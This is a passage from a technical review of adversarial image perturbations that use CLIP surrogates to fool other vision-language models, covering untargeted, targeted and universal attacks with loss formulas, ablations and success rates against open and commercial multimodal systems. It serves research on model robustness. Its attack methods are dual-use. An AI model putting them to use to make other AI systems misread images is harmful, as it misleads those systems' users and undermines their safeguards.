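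Three earlier methods did far less damage than PRM. One maximised the Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed features, another reduced the variation within the features, and the third, the conventional attack, raised the training loss of a segmentation model. None of them pushed LLaVA's caption score below 100. An output loss is also a poor choice here because the conventional attack transferred poorly between segmentation models. Computed on SAN, it reduced SAN's own score to 7.1 but lowered DeOP's only from 48.7 to 37.2. PRM used only the public CLIP encoder and brought both scores below 7, doing slightly more damage to SAN than the white-box attack computed on SAN itself.

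Attacks usually worked better when the surrogate's encoder architecture matched the target's, most clearly for SAN and FC-CLIP. However, ConvNeXt-L was the better surrogate against all six detectors, even though five of them use ViT-B/16. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use a ViT-L/14 encoder, which matches neither surrogate exactly, but the vision transformer surrogate was much more effective against them than ConvNeXt-L.

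Different victim models also tended to make the same mistake. In one perturbed photograph of a dog, most of them wrongly identified a person, whatever their task. This would be expected if the perturbation changes content that all the models process similarly, though "person" is also the most common category in the detectors' training data.

### Which vectors to disturb

Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on segmentation. CAT-Seg, a segmentation model with a ViT-B/16 encoder, scored 46.2 on clean images and 4.2 under the full attack. Its score was 22.2 when the attack disturbed only the class tokens, 12.1 when it treated all the features as one long vector instead of comparing them patch by patch, and 10.2 when it targeted a single middle layer. They report a score of 11.2 for attacking only the last layer, but for six of the seven victim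 models, the scores in this test are identical to those in a separate test without random image rescaling, so one set is probably a copying error.

The surrogate's training mattered as much as the loss. CAT-Seg scored 24.4 when the attack used an encoder with the same architecture but trained to classify ImageNet photographs. With this encoder, the advantage of cosine similarity over Euclidean distance also shrank from about 23 points to 11 or less, which supports the idea that a feature vector's direction carries more meaning in CLIP than in an ordinary classifier.

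*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang et al., 2025) tested the same choices on multimodal models. In its main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, but has no access to the language model. Lowering the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch tokens in the encoder's output cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 10.8, with a perturbation of only 2/255. The score fell only to 43.6 when the attack targeted the class token, to 22.0 when it targeted both kinds of token, and to 46.9 when it used Euclidean distance on the patch tokens.

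Patch tokens make the better target because LLaVA's language model receives nothing else from the encoder. If the connector is linear, with weight matrix $W$, Mei and colleagues show that a change $\Delta z$ in the patch tokens changes the language model's input by at least:

$$\lVert \Delta z_m \rVert \geq \sigma_{\min}(W) \, \lVert \Delta z \rVert$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the connector can scale any vector. If this factor is greater than zero, the connector cannot cancel the disturbance. The bound applies only to linear connectors, and a changed input does not guarantee a different answer.

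Perturbations from the ordinary CLIP model had uneven effects on three victims with other encoders. At 16/255, they lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score by 43%, but those of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only 5% to 6%. Perturbations from FARE, a version of CLIP hardened by adversarial fine-tuning, lowered MiniGPT-4's score by 91%, mPLUG-Owl2's by 33% and Qwen-VL's by 27%. Mei and colleagues think that small, model-specific changes no longer fool the hardened encoder, so the attack has to make larger changes to the image's meaning, which also affect other models.

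### Attacking attention

PRM changes the tokens themselves. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, also attacked the way tokens exchange information. In each attention head of a transformer layer, a matrix $A$ records how much each token draws from every other token. Each row adds up to 1. For the last layer, the attack minimises the overlap between the clean and perturbed matrices:

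$$L_{\mathrm{atn}} = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r,c} A^{\mathrm{clean}}_{h,r,c} \, A^{\mathrm{adv}}_{h,r,c}$$

The sums run over the heads h and all pairs of the n patch tokens. The loss is large when the perturbed image has high attention where the clean image had it. To lower the loss, the attack has to reduce those attention weights. Each row of weights adds up to 1, so the attention moves to tokens that received less of it before. A second term pushes the embedding away from its clean value.

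Which term did more damage depended on the task. Matching photographs to captions relies on CLIP's embedding of the whole image, and on one dataset the embedding term alone made CLIP miss the correct caption 99.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the attention term. The attention term did more damage to captioning by a version of BLIP-2 with a ViT-L encoder, the same size as the CLIP surrogate. At 8/255, the model's caption score fell from 129 to 19 with the embedding term, 8 with the attention term and 7 with both. In tests on DINOv2, the attention term reduced a segmentation score from 0.42 to 0.008, while the embedding term reduced it to 0.026. Segmentation and captioning depend on where things are in the image, and attention carries much of that information between patches.

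However, the attack did not transfer well. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the combined loss made the retrieval models ALBEF and TCL miss the correct caption in only 2.4% and 5.5% of cases, and a convolutional version of CLIP in 6.4%. An older attack that changes both image and text did somewhat better on all three, but never exceeded 11.3%. Silva and colleagues conclude that transfer remains an open problem. Their results are good evidence that attention is a weak point when the attacker has the victim's encoder, but they offer little evidence that attacking attention works against other encoders.

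### Concentrating the perturbation on meaningful regions

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines why encoder attacks fail on multimodal models with unfamiliar encoders. It compares the 20% of image patches that matter most to LLaVA with the 20% that matter most to a CLIP ViT-L encoder. The overlap, measured as the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set, was 0.112. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.111, so CLIP's own attention predicted LLaVA's important patches no better than chance. Selecting the patches that make CLIP match the image to a written description raised the overlap to 0.223, which still means that only a little over a third of the important patches were shared.

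The Grounding-Driven Attack uses this second kind of map. A captioning model first describes the image in a short sentence. The attack then scores each patch by how much it contributes to CLIP's similarity between the image and the sentence, and allows larger changes where the score is high. If $M_{ij}$ is the score at a pixel and $\bar{M}$ is the average score, the budget for that pixel is:

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = r\varepsilon + (1-r)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{M_{ij}}{\bar{M}}$$

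The number r sets the share of the budget that every pixel receives equally. The loss has three parts, which move the image's embedding away from the sentence's, all the tokens away from their clean values, and the patches matching each noun phrase in the sentence away from their clean average.

The budget ε is now an average over the image instead of a limit on each pixel. With ε = 8/255 and r = 0.5, a pixel with three times the average score could change by 16/255. Comparisons with other attacks at 8/255 are therefore not quite equal, although by standard measures of image quality the results were about as close to the originals as those of other attacks.

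Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 and tested them on six open multimodal models. A caption attack succeeded if another multimodal model judged that the attacked model's caption no longer fitted the clean image. The table compares the new attack with VT-Attack, an earlier method that disturbs tokens and the relations between them. The last two columns give the attacked models' error rates in sorting small photographs into ten classes.

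| Victim | Encoder | Captions: VT-Attack | Captions: new attack | Classification: clean | Classification: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 54.0% | 99.6% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% | 28.4% | 84.0% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% | 17.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own | 31.4% | 39.0% | 9.6% | 51.0% |
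| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 54.6% |

Victim models with encoders unlike CLIP were harder to fool, but the attack still changed many of their answers. The classification results are more convincing because they include an error rate for clean images. The caption results have no such baseline, and the true effect on captions is probably smaller than the table's figures indicate. One weak attack, designed for image classifiers, left the CLIP similarity between LLaVA's captions and the images unchanged, but the judge counted 17.6% of those captions as successful attacks.

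LLaVA's result is puzzling because Mei and colleagues nearly destroyed its captions at a quarter of this budget, also using CLIP ViT-L/14. The two studies may have used different versions of the encoder or prepared the images differently.

Part of the improvement comes from concentrating the budget. With the same loss but an equal limit for every pixel, caption success was about six to eight points lower, at 48.8% on LLaVA, 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% on InternVL3. The choice of surrogate mattered more. Against LLaVA, success fell from 55.4% to 36.6% with CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, barely above the weak attack's 17.6%. With a single CLIP surrogate, the attack reached only 16.6% on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

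## How is CLIP used to make other models see a chosen image?

In a targeted attack on a multimodal model, the attacker perturbs a source image until other models describe it as if it were a chosen target image. In one example from Nie and colleagues, the source image shows a butterfly and the target shows a person asleep among cats. The perturbed image still looks like a butterfly to humans, but Gemini 3.1 described a person sleeping in bed with several cats.

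### The targeted objective

Write $f$ for the surrogate's image encoder, $x_s$ for the source image and $x_t$ for the target image. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; \cos\left(f(x_s+\delta),\, f(x_t)\right)$$

$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any colour value. This attack raises an image's similarity to a different image, whereas Away From Start lowers its similarity to its own clean version. The signed-gradient update works as before. The target can also be a caption, in which case the caption's embedding replaces $f(x_t)$.

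Moving an embedding to a chosen target is harder than just moving it away from its original position. It can move away in hundreds of directions, and many of them will cause some error, but few lead to the target. Early transfer attacks on classifiers had the same difficulty.

### Why a match in CLIP's space can change a description

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that many multimodal models use CLIP or one of its variants as a frozen encoder, meaning that developers leave its weights unchanged while they train the rest of the system. The language model has learned to write about cats when it receives the vectors that CLIP produces for cats. If a perturbed image of a butterfly produces similar vectors, the language model has no other information with which to tell the two apart.

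Even with an identical encoder, the match is incomplete. The objective above usually compares the class tokens, but LLaVA's language model takes the patch tokens as input, and some of those may still represent a butterfly.

A pattern that CLIP recognizes as a cat will fool a victim model with a different encoder only if that encoder also recognizes it as a cat. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that the perturbation must therefore convey the target's meaning to different encoders instead of exploiting one surrogate's weaknesses. Much of the work since 2023 tries to keep the attack from raising the surrogate's similarity score through changes that no other model responds to.

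Most of these studies measure success by having a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the victim model's caption for the perturbed image is to its caption for the target image. Nie and colleagues require a score above 0.5, but the 2025 study that introduced M-Attack, described below, uses a lower threshold of 0.3.

### The first attacks on open models and Bard

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackVLM, from 2023, as the first targeted transfer attack on large multimodal models. AttackVLM used CLIP and BLIP as surrogates to make adversarial images, then transferred them to open models such as MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and BLIP-2. Matching the embedding of a target image worked better than matching that of a target sentence, and most later attacks also match a target image. One likely reason it worked better is that an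 image's embedding contains details that a short sentence leaves out.

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared two attacks on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, each with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on 100 images. The image embedding attack was untargeted and pushed the image's embedding away from that of the clean image in three encoders (an ordinary vision transformer, CLIP and the one in BLIP-2). The text description attack raised the probability that three open multimodal models would write a sentence chosen by the attacker. Dong and colleagues used a target sentence because an image has many correct descriptions, so making one less likely would lead the model to write another.

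Dong and colleagues counted either attack as successful if Bard named any wrong object as the main one. The embedding attack succeeded on 22% of images and the text attack on 10%. They suggest that commercial and open systems have similar vision encoders but very different language models, so an attack that depends on the surrogate's language model transfers less well. The images that fooled Bard still fooled it when the user phrased the request differently. The same set of images, made with the embedding attack, fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time.

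In a smaller test, attacks using an ensemble of encoders fooled Bard more often than attacks using a single encoder. Attacks using one of the three encoders succeeded on at most 5% of images, those using two on 10% to 15%, and those using all three on 20%. The test used only 20 images, so the best result amounts to four successes.

### Weaknesses common to an ensemble

Attacks on several surrogates at once usually average the surrogates' losses. If the surrogates are classifiers that share a list of labels, an attack can instead average their scores for each label and compute a single loss. Embeddings can't be averaged this way because their length and meaning differ between encoders, so attacks on CLIP average the losses or similarities.

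An average can look good because the attack does very well on one surrogate and poorly on the rest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, asked what kind of solution would also work on an unseen model. They define the loss so that a low value means a successful attack. Near a local minimum, a model's loss is approximately a quadratic function, so the average loss over all possible victims is about:

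$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the perturbed image, $p_i$ is the nearest point where model i's loss has a local minimum, and $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves there. Chen and colleagues argue that there is little room to improve the first term, because different local minima of a neural network have nearly the same value. They concentrate on the second term, for which they derive a limit:

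$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\right] \leq \mathbb{E}_i\left[\lVert H_i\rVert_F\right]\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\lVert x-p_i\rVert^2\right]$$

The derivation assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated. The limit is low if the loss is flat around the image and the image is close to every model's minimum. Chen and colleagues call such an image a common weakness. Suppose, in one dimension, the image is 1 unit from a victim's minimum. The victim's loss is then 5 above its lowest value if the curvature is 10, and 0.5 above if the curvature is 1.

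The Common Weakness Attack looks for such points in two ways. To find flat regions, it first moves the image a short distance in the direction that most harms the attack, then computes the gradient there and uses it to step back towards success. This technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, is also abbreviated SAM but is unrelated to the Segment Anything Model. To stay close to each model's minimum, the attack takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, starting from where the last one ended, and uses the total movement as the direction of the real step. This favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree, the closest measurable substitute for agreement with the victim's gradient.

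Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 31 image classifiers, and it beat a standard ensemble attack by 30% against the best-defended ones. Dong and colleagues used it on Bard, together with random changes to the image's frequency spectrum. But better optimisation was not enough for targeted attacks on newer systems. When Li, Zhao and colleagues ran this combination as a baseline, it reached no more than 9% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, even at their low threshold.

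### M-Attack and random crops

Li, Zhao and colleagues began by examining earlier attacks that had failed. The perturbations in these attacks had values spread almost evenly over the permitted range, with little visible structure. The attacked models often detected something unusual in the image but could not identify it. In 6% to 29% of failed attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 45% to 76% of those on Gemini 2.0, the model described the image vaguely, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

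M-Attack changes what the surrogates compare. At each step, it:

1. cuts a random crop, at least half the area of the image, from the perturbed source and enlarges it to full size;
2. cuts a crop from the target image in the same way;
3. computes the cosine similarity between the two crops' embeddings on each of three CLIP models, and averages the results;
4. uses the gradient to update the part of the source image inside the crop.

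When an attack compares whole images, only the perturbation's combined effect matters, so a faint pattern spread across the entire picture can raise the similarity even if no single part of it is meaningful. Random cropping removes parts of this pattern at every step, and enlarging the crop changes the pattern's size and its position relative to the encoder's patches. Only changes that look like the target in a partial view, such as a recognisable piece of an object, keep working.

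The crops also overlap, so successive steps build on each other. A crop with half the image's area and the same proportions has sides 71% as long as the original's, so it always includes the central 41% of the width and height. This central region is therefore updated at every step, and the perturbation accumulates there.

In the ablations, comparing whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer, so an attacker cannot judge a perturbation by its similarity score alone. Cropping the source was essential, but cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the source also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Replacing the ensemble with a single model cut success by about 40%. The three CLIP models use patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and Li, Zhao and colleagues observed that small patches produced finer detail and large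 patches produced a better overall structure.

Victim models still usually described only part of the target image. Each target image had several keyword labels, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

### Matching parts of the target

M-Attack compares only one embedding per crop. *FOA-Attack*, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), also compares the patch tokens. It groups each image's tokens into a few clusters, represents each cluster by its centre, and matches clusters in the perturbed image to the target clusters they should move towards.

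This is an optimal transport problem. Each cluster has a fixed amount of weight, and the method looks for the cheapest way to move all the weight from one image's clusters to the other's:

$$\min_{T \geq 0} \; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between cluster i in the perturbed image and cluster j in the target, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight moved between them. The weights moved from or to each cluster must add up to that cluster's fixed weight. If both images contain a patch of wall, for example, the plan with the lowest total weighted dissimilarity will usually match the two patches. The attack changes the image to reduce this total while also making the overall embeddings more similar. On six open multimodal models, with the 0.3 threshold, its average success rate was 84%, compared with 73% for M-Attack.

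When a cluster has no good counterpart, the fixed weights still require its full weight to be matched, so the attack may optimise for a resemblance that exists only in the surrogate. Jia and colleagues' extension, IAU-FOA, relaxes this requirement for poorly matched clusters. It also varies the image's brightness and colour balance during the attack, and gives more influence to the surrogates in which the image's similarity to the target is rising fastest.

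### Steadier gradients

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in M-Attack's random crops. They kept the target fixed, took two random crops of the source and compared the gradients in the area the crops shared. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the combined area. When the target crop also changed, as it does in M-Attack, the similarity between gradients at successive steps was close to zero.

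This happens because a vision transformer divides an image into a fixed grid of patches. Shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the pixels in every patch, which alters the tokens and the attention between them. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, were much more stable. Cropping the target causes a separate problem because it moves the point the attack optimizes toward.

M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K crops at every step. Suppose that a single crop's gradient has variance σ² around the direction common to all crops, and that the deviations of different crops have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then at most:

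$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ρ = 0.2, averaging 10 crops reduces the variance to 28% of σ², and averaging 100 reduces it only to 21%. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that ten crops provided most of the benefit.

M-Attack-V2 also makes the target more stable. It adds a few other images with similar content and alters each one only slightly, instead of cropping the target heavily. The attack then aims at a small region of related embeddings rather than a single embedding that keeps changing. A running average of past gradients smooths the updates further, and a revised set of surrogates covers a wider mix of patch sizes. Together, these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2, and the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60%.

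### More varied surrogates and a push away from the source

The attacks above rely on encoders trained to match images with text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, argue that the resulting perturbations reflect the biases of that kind of training. Their attack, MPCAttack, adds DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and InternVL3, an open multimodal model. InternVL3 also generates captions for the source and target images, and the attack blends the CLIP embedding of each caption with that of its image.

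For each image, MPCAttack scales the three models' features to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. Let $s_t$ be the cosine similarity between the perturbed image's vector and the target's, and $s_s$ its similarity to the clean source's vector. Apart from a constant that adjusts the balance between them, the loss is:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{e^{s_t/\tau}+e^{s_s/\tau}}$$

This is CLIP's training loss with only two candidates. Lowering it pulls the image towards the target and pushes it away from the source, which earlier objectives did only indirectly.

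Optimising the features jointly adds little to ordinary ensemble averaging, though Li, Xu and colleagues credit it with part of the improvement. Each joint vector is made of three parts of length 1, so the cosine similarity of two joint vectors is the average of the three separate similarities. The gain more probably comes from the different surrogates, the captions and the push away from the source.

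The average success rate across four open models was 63.3%, compared with 48.6% for FOA-Attack. One of the four, a larger InternVL3 model, is related to the surrogate, but the rate also rose on the other three, including from 20.0% to 32.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

VCP-Attack also pushes the image's embedding away from the source. It uses sets of reference images for both the target and the source, and compares embeddings only along the directions in which these references vary most. These directions are meant to capture broad differences in content that many encoders represent alike. On the same 1,000 images, the ten leading directions of different surrogates had an average overlap of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The attack succeeded 94.2% of the time on average across seven open models, and 86.2% without the source references. The criterion for success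 was easier to meet than in the other studies, because a caption only had to be closer in meaning to the target than to the source.

### How O-Attack works

Nie and colleagues' method, O-Attack, uses the same three CLIP models as M-Attack. After comparing layers, they chose several late ones instead of only the last.

The attack first selects a block of late layers in each encoder that represent images or texts much as the last layer does. It takes the class token after each selected image layer and passes it through the final projection, which CLIP normally applies only at the end. This puts the tokens into the shared space of images and texts. The attack does the same with the selected layers of the text encoder. Earlier layers are not useful here because their image and text representations do not yet align.

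A perturbation could still fit three fixed networks too closely, so O-Attack uses dropout, which sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random. Developers normally use dropout in training, but here it changes the surrogates slightly on every pass. This makes a perturbation that depends on a few particular values unreliable. The maximum share of values removed rises as the attack proceeds, so the early steps have a fairly stable direction and the later ones are subject to more variation.

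At each step, the attack makes several random crops, or views, of the perturbed image. For every combination of surrogate and view, it computes an image score and a text score, averaged over the selected image layers:

- The image score is the cosine similarity between the perturbed image and the target image.
- The text score is the perturbed image's similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the source.

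Let $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v^2$ be the mean and variance of the image scores over all these combinations, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ those of the text scores. The attack minimises:

$$L = -\mu_v + \lambda_v\sigma_v^2 + \alpha\left(-\mu_t + \lambda_t\sigma_t^2\right)$$

The constants $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_t$ set the penalties for variance, and α sets the importance of the text. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three surrogates and another scores 0.5 on all of them. An ordinary ensemble average is the same for both. O-Attack's loss favors the second, because the first perturbation would barely affect a victim that resembles the third surrogate. The loss also has to include the means, because a perturbation that fails equally on every surrogate has low variance too.

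Nie and colleagues make this argument precise. If the victim's score is a weighted mixture of the scores that the attack samples, its expected value is at least:

$$\mu - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$$

The number κ measures how far the weights depart from those used in the attack. A victim that behaves exactly like one of three equally weighted surrogates has κ = 2. The guaranteed score is then about 0.04 for the uneven perturbation and 0.5 for the even one. Nobody knows whether a commercial model's response is close to a weighted mixture of the surrogates' responses, and Nie and colleagues note that similar representations do not prove that it is.

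### O-Attack's ablations

Nie and colleagues removed parts of the attack and measured the average success rate on six commercial models, at a budget of 16/255 and with a threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| M-Attack, with the same three surrogates | 39.7% |
| O-Attack with only the mean-and-variance loss | 59.8% |
| With text, but without late image layers or dropout | 60.7% |
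| With late image layers and dropout, but without text | 64.2% |
| With text and late image layers, but without dropout | 71.2% |
| Full O-Attack | 81.4% |

The largest difference, between M-Attack and the version with only the new loss, is the hardest to interpret because the standard O-Attack uses ten views at each step while M-Attack uses one, and the results on M-Attack-V2 suggest that extra crops alone help a great deal. None of these tests isolates the variance penalty.

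Dropout adds about ten points to the success rate, but only with the right schedule. Three other schedules reached 72.7% to 75.8%, not far above the 71.2% without dropout. The reduced versions in the table and the alternative schedules have whole-number success rates on every model. Each rate therefore probably comes from about 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the full attack, so gaps of a few points mean little. The full attack averaged 81.7% on 14 other multimodal models, so it does not seem to depend on these six victim models.

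The surrogate tests are the clearest evidence that the method matters more than the number of models. Adding a fourth CLIP model raised average success only from 81.4% to 82.2%. Smaller sets reached 74.9% and 70.3%, and a single CLIP model still reached 60.0%, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack with three.

Using more views also helps, but it takes longer. With three views, O-Attack reached 71.7% and took about 86 seconds per image on one graphics card. With ten, it reached 81.4% in about 245 seconds. MPCAttack reached 69.7% in 79 seconds, which is close to O-Attack with three views, but it needs more surrogates. FOA-Attack took longer than either, at about 284 seconds.

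When Nie and colleagues amplified the perturbations to make them visible, those from M-Attack and FOA-Attack looked fragmented, but O-Attack's contained recognisable outlines of objects from the target image. This suggests that O-Attack works partly by adding a very faint version of the target, using features that many encoders detect, and not only by exploiting quirks of CLIP. Some victim models seem to have detected both images. For example, Seed 2.0, which O-Attack fooled least often, described one perturbed photograph of a camera as a composite scene.

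## Can one perturbation work on many images and many models?

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, which takes O-Attack about four minutes. An attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation once, in advance, and reuse it on many images. Some universal perturbations computed on CLIP encoders also fool models that the attacker never had access to.

### How attackers train a universal perturbation

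The attacker needs a surrogate encoder $f$ and a collection $D$ of ordinary images. An untargeted attack looks for the pattern δ that solves:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\cos\left(f(x+\delta), f(x)\right)\right]$$

This is the objective of Away From Start, averaged over many images that all receive the same δ. At each iteration, the attacker adds the current δ to a batch of images, averages the gradients and takes a signed step. The search starts from random noise, as in PRM.

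The averaging determines what the pattern can exploit. Let $g_i(x)$ be the gradient for colour value i when the image is x. To first order, the left side below is how far one shared step lowers the average similarity, and the right side is what a separate step for each image would achieve:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i \left|\mathbb{E}_x[g_i(x)]\right| \;\leq\; \varepsilon\sum_i \mathbb{E}_x\left[|g_i(x)|\right]$$

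Suppose four images have gradients of 3, −2, 2 and −1 at the same colour value. Separate perturbations could move that value in the best direction for each image, with an average effect of 2ε. A shared perturbation has to move it in the same direction for all four, which reduces the average effect to 0.5ε. Changes that depend on the content of one picture mostly cancel out, so a universal perturbation has to exploit changes that affect the encoder regardless of the picture.

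Universal attacks are weaker than image-specific attacks at the same perturbation budget, and most universal attacks on CLIP use a budget of 12/255. They can also overfit to the surrogate, as happened when Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on images without clear content.

### AdvCLIP, ETU and C-PGC

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has the victim's CLIP encoder but does not know what the victim uses it for. The attack places a patch covering about 3% of the image in the bottom right corner. A generator network produces the patch from fixed random noise and is trained to move each patched image's embedding away from those of the clean image and its caption, and to change which images are neighbours in the embedding space. One patch worked across several datasets and on both retrieval and classification. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it lowered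 retrieval scores on one dataset by 67.0 points for image queries and 58.5 for text queries, compared with 30.0 and 20.5 for the best earlier universal attack. But the patch does not transfer between encoders. When Huang and colleagues tried it on a range of other CLIP encoders, those encoders lost only about 3% of their classification accuracy.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduced ETU, an early attempt to fool unseen models with one faint pattern spread over the whole image. During training, the attack enlarges random pieces of the pattern to full size so that each piece does damage by itself. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the pattern made that model miss the correct caption for 93.6% of images. The rate was 78.6% for a ResNet-50 CLIP, 43.5% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 32.4% for ALBEF. One variant reached 96.8%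 on the surrogate but only 24.7% on ALBEF, which is consistent with overfitting. These tests used a different photograph collection from the one used in training. The study's other retrieval tests used the same images for training and testing, which probably inflates their results.

*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) attacks CLIP by reversing its training method. The attack, C-PGC, trains a generator on 30,000 captioned images with a loss that treats a perturbed image's real captions as mismatches and the captions least like the image as matches. With a CLIP vision transformer as the surrogate, ALBEF missed the correct caption for 49.9% of images from a collection not used in training. C-PGC also replaces one word of each text, however, so this figure is not directly comparable with ETU's. The attack did far less damage at 4/255, which Fang and colleagues attribute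 to the pattern being too small to carry information that works on many images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) continues this approach, also learning a pattern and a replacement word on one surrogate.

Huang and colleagues compared the image patterns alone on nine CLIP encoders. C-PGC's best pattern removed 51.6% of classification accuracy, ETU's removed 49.8%, and a pattern designed for ordinary image classifiers removed 50.8%, so the losses designed for CLIP gave no clear advantage.

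### X-Transfer's loss and its pools of encoders

Huang and colleagues presented X-Transfer at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. It keeps the simple loss above but computes it on many encoders. If the attack uses k encoders at a given step, it minimises:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\cos\left(f_i(x+\delta), f_i(x)\right)\right]$$

Each term compares an encoder only with itself, so the pool can mix different designs, embedding lengths and training losses.

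An ordinary ensemble computes a gradient on every surrogate at every step, so each added surrogate means more computation. X-Transfer instead draws a few encoders from a large pool at each step. The smallest pool has 16 CLIP encoders, four each of two convolutional designs (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two sizes of vision transformer (ViT-B and ViT-L). The pools of 32 and 64 also include much larger encoders. The attack uses 4 encoders per step from the pool of 16, 8 from the pool of 32 and 16 from the pool of 64. No pool contains a victim model's encoder.

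### How X-Transfer picks encoders

The choice resembles a problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between machines that have paid well and machines that few plays have tested. A standard solution gives each option an upper-confidence-bound score and plays the highest:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_i = R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

In X-Transfer, $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between encoder i's clean and perturbed embeddings, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has picked that encoder, and n is the total number of picks. A high similarity means the pattern has not yet fooled the encoder. Because this similarity is the "payout", the rule favors the encoders where the pattern works worst when choosing the next step. The second term is a bonus for encoders that the attack has seldom picked, whose running averages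 may be out of date.

Suppose a pool has four encoders, the attack has made 1,000 picks so far, and it now needs two encoders.

| Encoder | Average similarity | Times picked | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 200 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.70 | 400 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.35 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.60 | 300 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The attack picks B and D, although it has already used them most, because their embeddings have moved least. A is the most fooled, so another step on it would probably gain little. If the attack had picked A instead of C 50 times, C's bonus would be 0.53 and its score 0.88, and the attack would now pick C instead of D. As the pattern starts to fool B, B's average similarity falls and the attack picks other encoders.

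### Results at 12/255

Huang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of the victim's clean score that the attack removes, so 50% means the score halved. The table compares X-Transfer with the best result from six earlier universal attacks and with the same loss on a single encoder. The first three rows are averages over nine CLIP encoders. The classification row covers eight datasets, and each of the other rows uses one.

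| Task | Earlier attacks | One encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | 51.6% | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Finding an image's caption | 43.8% | 42.3% | 63.7% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Finding a caption's image | 35.7% | 34.5% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Captions, LLaVA | 17.2% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Captions, BLIP-2 | 13.0% | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
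| Questions, LLaVA | 11.7% | 17.8% | 23.5% | 30.2% | 31.5% |
| Questions, BLIP-2 | 17.2% | 22.7% | 39.8% | 53.2% | 53.7% |

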